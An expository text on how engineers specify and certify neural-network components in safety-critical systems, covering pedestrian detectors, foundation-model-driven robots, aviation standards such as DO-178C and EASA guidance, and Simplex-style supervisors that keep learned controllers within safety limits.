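A pedestrian detector has a clear purpose, which is to report the people in view. Its specification would have to give the correct output for any camera image, but nobody can define a pedestrian as a pattern of pixels. The same person produces very different pixels in sunlight and in rain, and a life-sized picture of a person in an advertisement can look much like a real one. Engineers therefore have people label example images, then use them to train and test the detector.

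Most proofs about image networks start from one example image. A tool tries to prove that no small change to that image would alter the network's answer. In one group of checks at the 2026 competition, the images represented camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group used two networks that correctly identified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images. A proof that such a network gives a stable answer for one image would not show that it identifies other images correctly.

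Some researchers avoid defining objects in pixels by adding a second network that generates the images. In checks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator received a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and produced a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tools then checked whether the network being tested estimated the distance correctly. The specification was therefore in terms of distance, which is what a braking system needs. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 checks and found 12 violations. However, the proofs covered only images the generator could produce, and real roads may look different.

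Engineers can also specify an error rate. They might require a detector to miss fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 in daylight. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets this requirement, they would have to test it on about 300,000 independent examples of pedestrians without a miss. The examples would also have to represent the streets where the car will drive, which is harder to establish than their number.

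Zheng and colleagues point out that a vehicle's safety requirements concern objects and their movements, not pixels. They would therefore specify what the detector must report to the rest of the system. For a pedestrian, the report would include the label, the evidence for it, the person's position, how long the information remains valid and how uncertain it is. A supervisor could use the report to slow the car when the uncertainty was high. However, the supervisor could not respond to a person the detector had missed completely, which is the problem of shared perception that the Cruise collision raised.

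### Robots that follow open-ended instructions

A robot controlled by a foundation model is harder to specify because people can ask it to do almost anything. Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear a table that holds dirty plates, a burning candle and the pills they have to take that evening. A complete specification would have to cover every request, every room and what each person meant by their request.

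Existing proofs cover only small parts of such systems. One group of checks in the 2026 competition concerned questions such as whether a user is talking to a machine. A language model converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a two-layer network then classified the list. The tools verified only the small network, not the language model, and only for numbers close to those of known sentences and their rewordings.

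Zheng and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot completely specify or analyse the behaviour of such systems by studying the model alone. Under their proposal, a foundation model would help to describe the scene and propose plans but would not control a machine directly. Conventional software would check the plans against explicit rules, which for the household robot might include a ban on moving a burning candle.

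They would also let foundation models draft specifications, which engineers would then check for consistency and trace back to the system's requirements. This could save a great deal of work, but a consistent specification can still be wrong. For example, human experts wrote the ACAS Xu property that 35 networks violated, and later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable.

### Three things to specify

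The objection that learned components have no specification combines three separate questions: whether engineers can specify a component's whole behaviour, whether they can specify a safety limit for the system that contains it, and whether they can specify the conditions for which they trained it.

| | Whole behaviour | Safety limit | Training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | The table, at 120 million points | Stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally when at the same height | Known ranges of distance and speed |
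| Pedestrian detector | Labelled examples only | The car must not hit anyone | Partly known, such as the cameras, weather and streets in the training images |
| Household robot | Not possible for open-ended requests | Possible for speed, force and forbidden areas, but not for every harm | Very hard to describe, since requests and homes vary so much |

If a learned controller runs in conditions it was not trained for, a sound supervisor can still keep the system safe, although it may have to intervene so often that the controller is useless. But if the supervisor relies on a learned detector, conditions outside the detector's training can make the supervisor fail. Engineers then need to know the limits of that training to argue that the system is safe.

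### How aviation rules deal with trained weights

Aviation authorities normally approve conventional aircraft software under DO-178C, a standard that RTCA published in December 2011. Developers refine the software's requirements into more detailed ones and write code to meet those. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that has no requirement. A requirement to release the gyroscopes after every use would have given reviewers a reason to check the exit path that caused Apollo's gyro-lock defect.

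For the most critical software, developers must also show that their tests have exercised every decision in the code and that each condition within a decision can by itself change that decision's result.

The code that runs a neural network could meet these demands fairly easily, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers cannot trace a weight to a requirement, since each weight affects many outputs and no engineer chose its value for a particular purpose. Testing every line of the code also reveals little about this behaviour, because a single input may run almost all of it.

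Engineers can still trace the network as a whole to a requirement, such as agreeing with the ACAS Xu table. Bak and Tran suggest making this easier by permanently rounding a network's inputs, so that it behaves like a large table and engineers can run it on every possible input. Rounding usually makes a controller slightly less accurate. The method also works only for networks with a few inputs, so it would not help with camera images.

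The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards new rules. In its guidance on machine learning, which it expanded in March 2024, EASA asks developers for evidence about the whole training process. They have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represents those conditions, and test how well the network performs on new data. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal based on this work and consulted on it until February 2026. Such a proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it.

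The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes between systems that stop learning before they enter service and systems that keep learning afterward, and it recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan for developing methods of approval and does not give manufacturers a complete set of requirements.

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a more detailed standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In 2021, their joint group published a list of the gaps in existing standards. The new standard was still a draft in 2025. Its first version concentrates on networks that engineers train before installation and then leave unchanged.

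These proposals partly make up for the missing link between requirements and weights with evidence about data, training and operating conditions. Proofs can add to that evidence. The verification competition included three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Engineers can't state the correct lifetime for every set of sensor readings, but they can require the estimate to change in the right direction as particular readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 checks on these networks. Collins Aerospace and EASA also published a joint report on such methods in April 2023.

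ASTM F3269, the standard for supervising unassured aircraft functions, instead requires the strongest evidence for the supervisor. A manufacturer could combine the two approaches, especially if its supervisor depended on a learned component.

### How much a supervisor has to know

A supervisor does not need to know what the learned controller ought to do, because the Simplex proof holds whatever commands the controller gives. This answers the objection about missing specifications. A monitor for ACAS Xu, for example, could have rejected the turn back into the intruder's path because of where that turn would lead, without needing a copy of the table.

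Safety alone is a low standard, however. Mehmood and colleagues note that the monitor in their version of Simplex could ensure safety by rejecting every new plan. Engineers still need evidence that the learned controller is good enough to be worth using, but they can get much of it from ordinary testing, where an occasional failure is acceptable.

The supervisor must also be able to measure how close the system is to its safety limit. For ACAS Xu, this means locating an intruding aircraft by radio, radar or camera. Measurement was easier on the satellite InnoCube, because its gyroscope measured rotation directly. A supervisor meant to stop a household robot from giving someone the wrong pills would have to identify the pills, probably with a learned component.

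The supervisor also needs a recovery that will still work when it intervenes. An intruder approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second from the edge of ACAS Xu's range would arrive in about 50 seconds. Even an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second could turn 90 degrees in 30 seconds and be more than 3,500 feet to one side when the intruder passed. But if a faster intruder turned to follow, no manoeuvre would be certain to work. Julian and Kochenderfer could not guarantee safety in such cases either.

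A recovery plan also has to keep working until people can intervene. A car can stop at the roadside, and a drone can fly to an emergency landing place. A group of aeroplanes cannot stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having them fly in separate circles, which gives people time to find a solution before the fuel runs out.

Finally, the safety limits must cover every harm that matters. A supervisor that only kept two aircraft apart might let the network turn one of them towards a mountain or a third aircraft. Engineers can add limits for terrain and other traffic because they know these are the main dangers. They could also limit the household robot's speed and grip force, but the robot could still throw the pills away without exceeding either limit.
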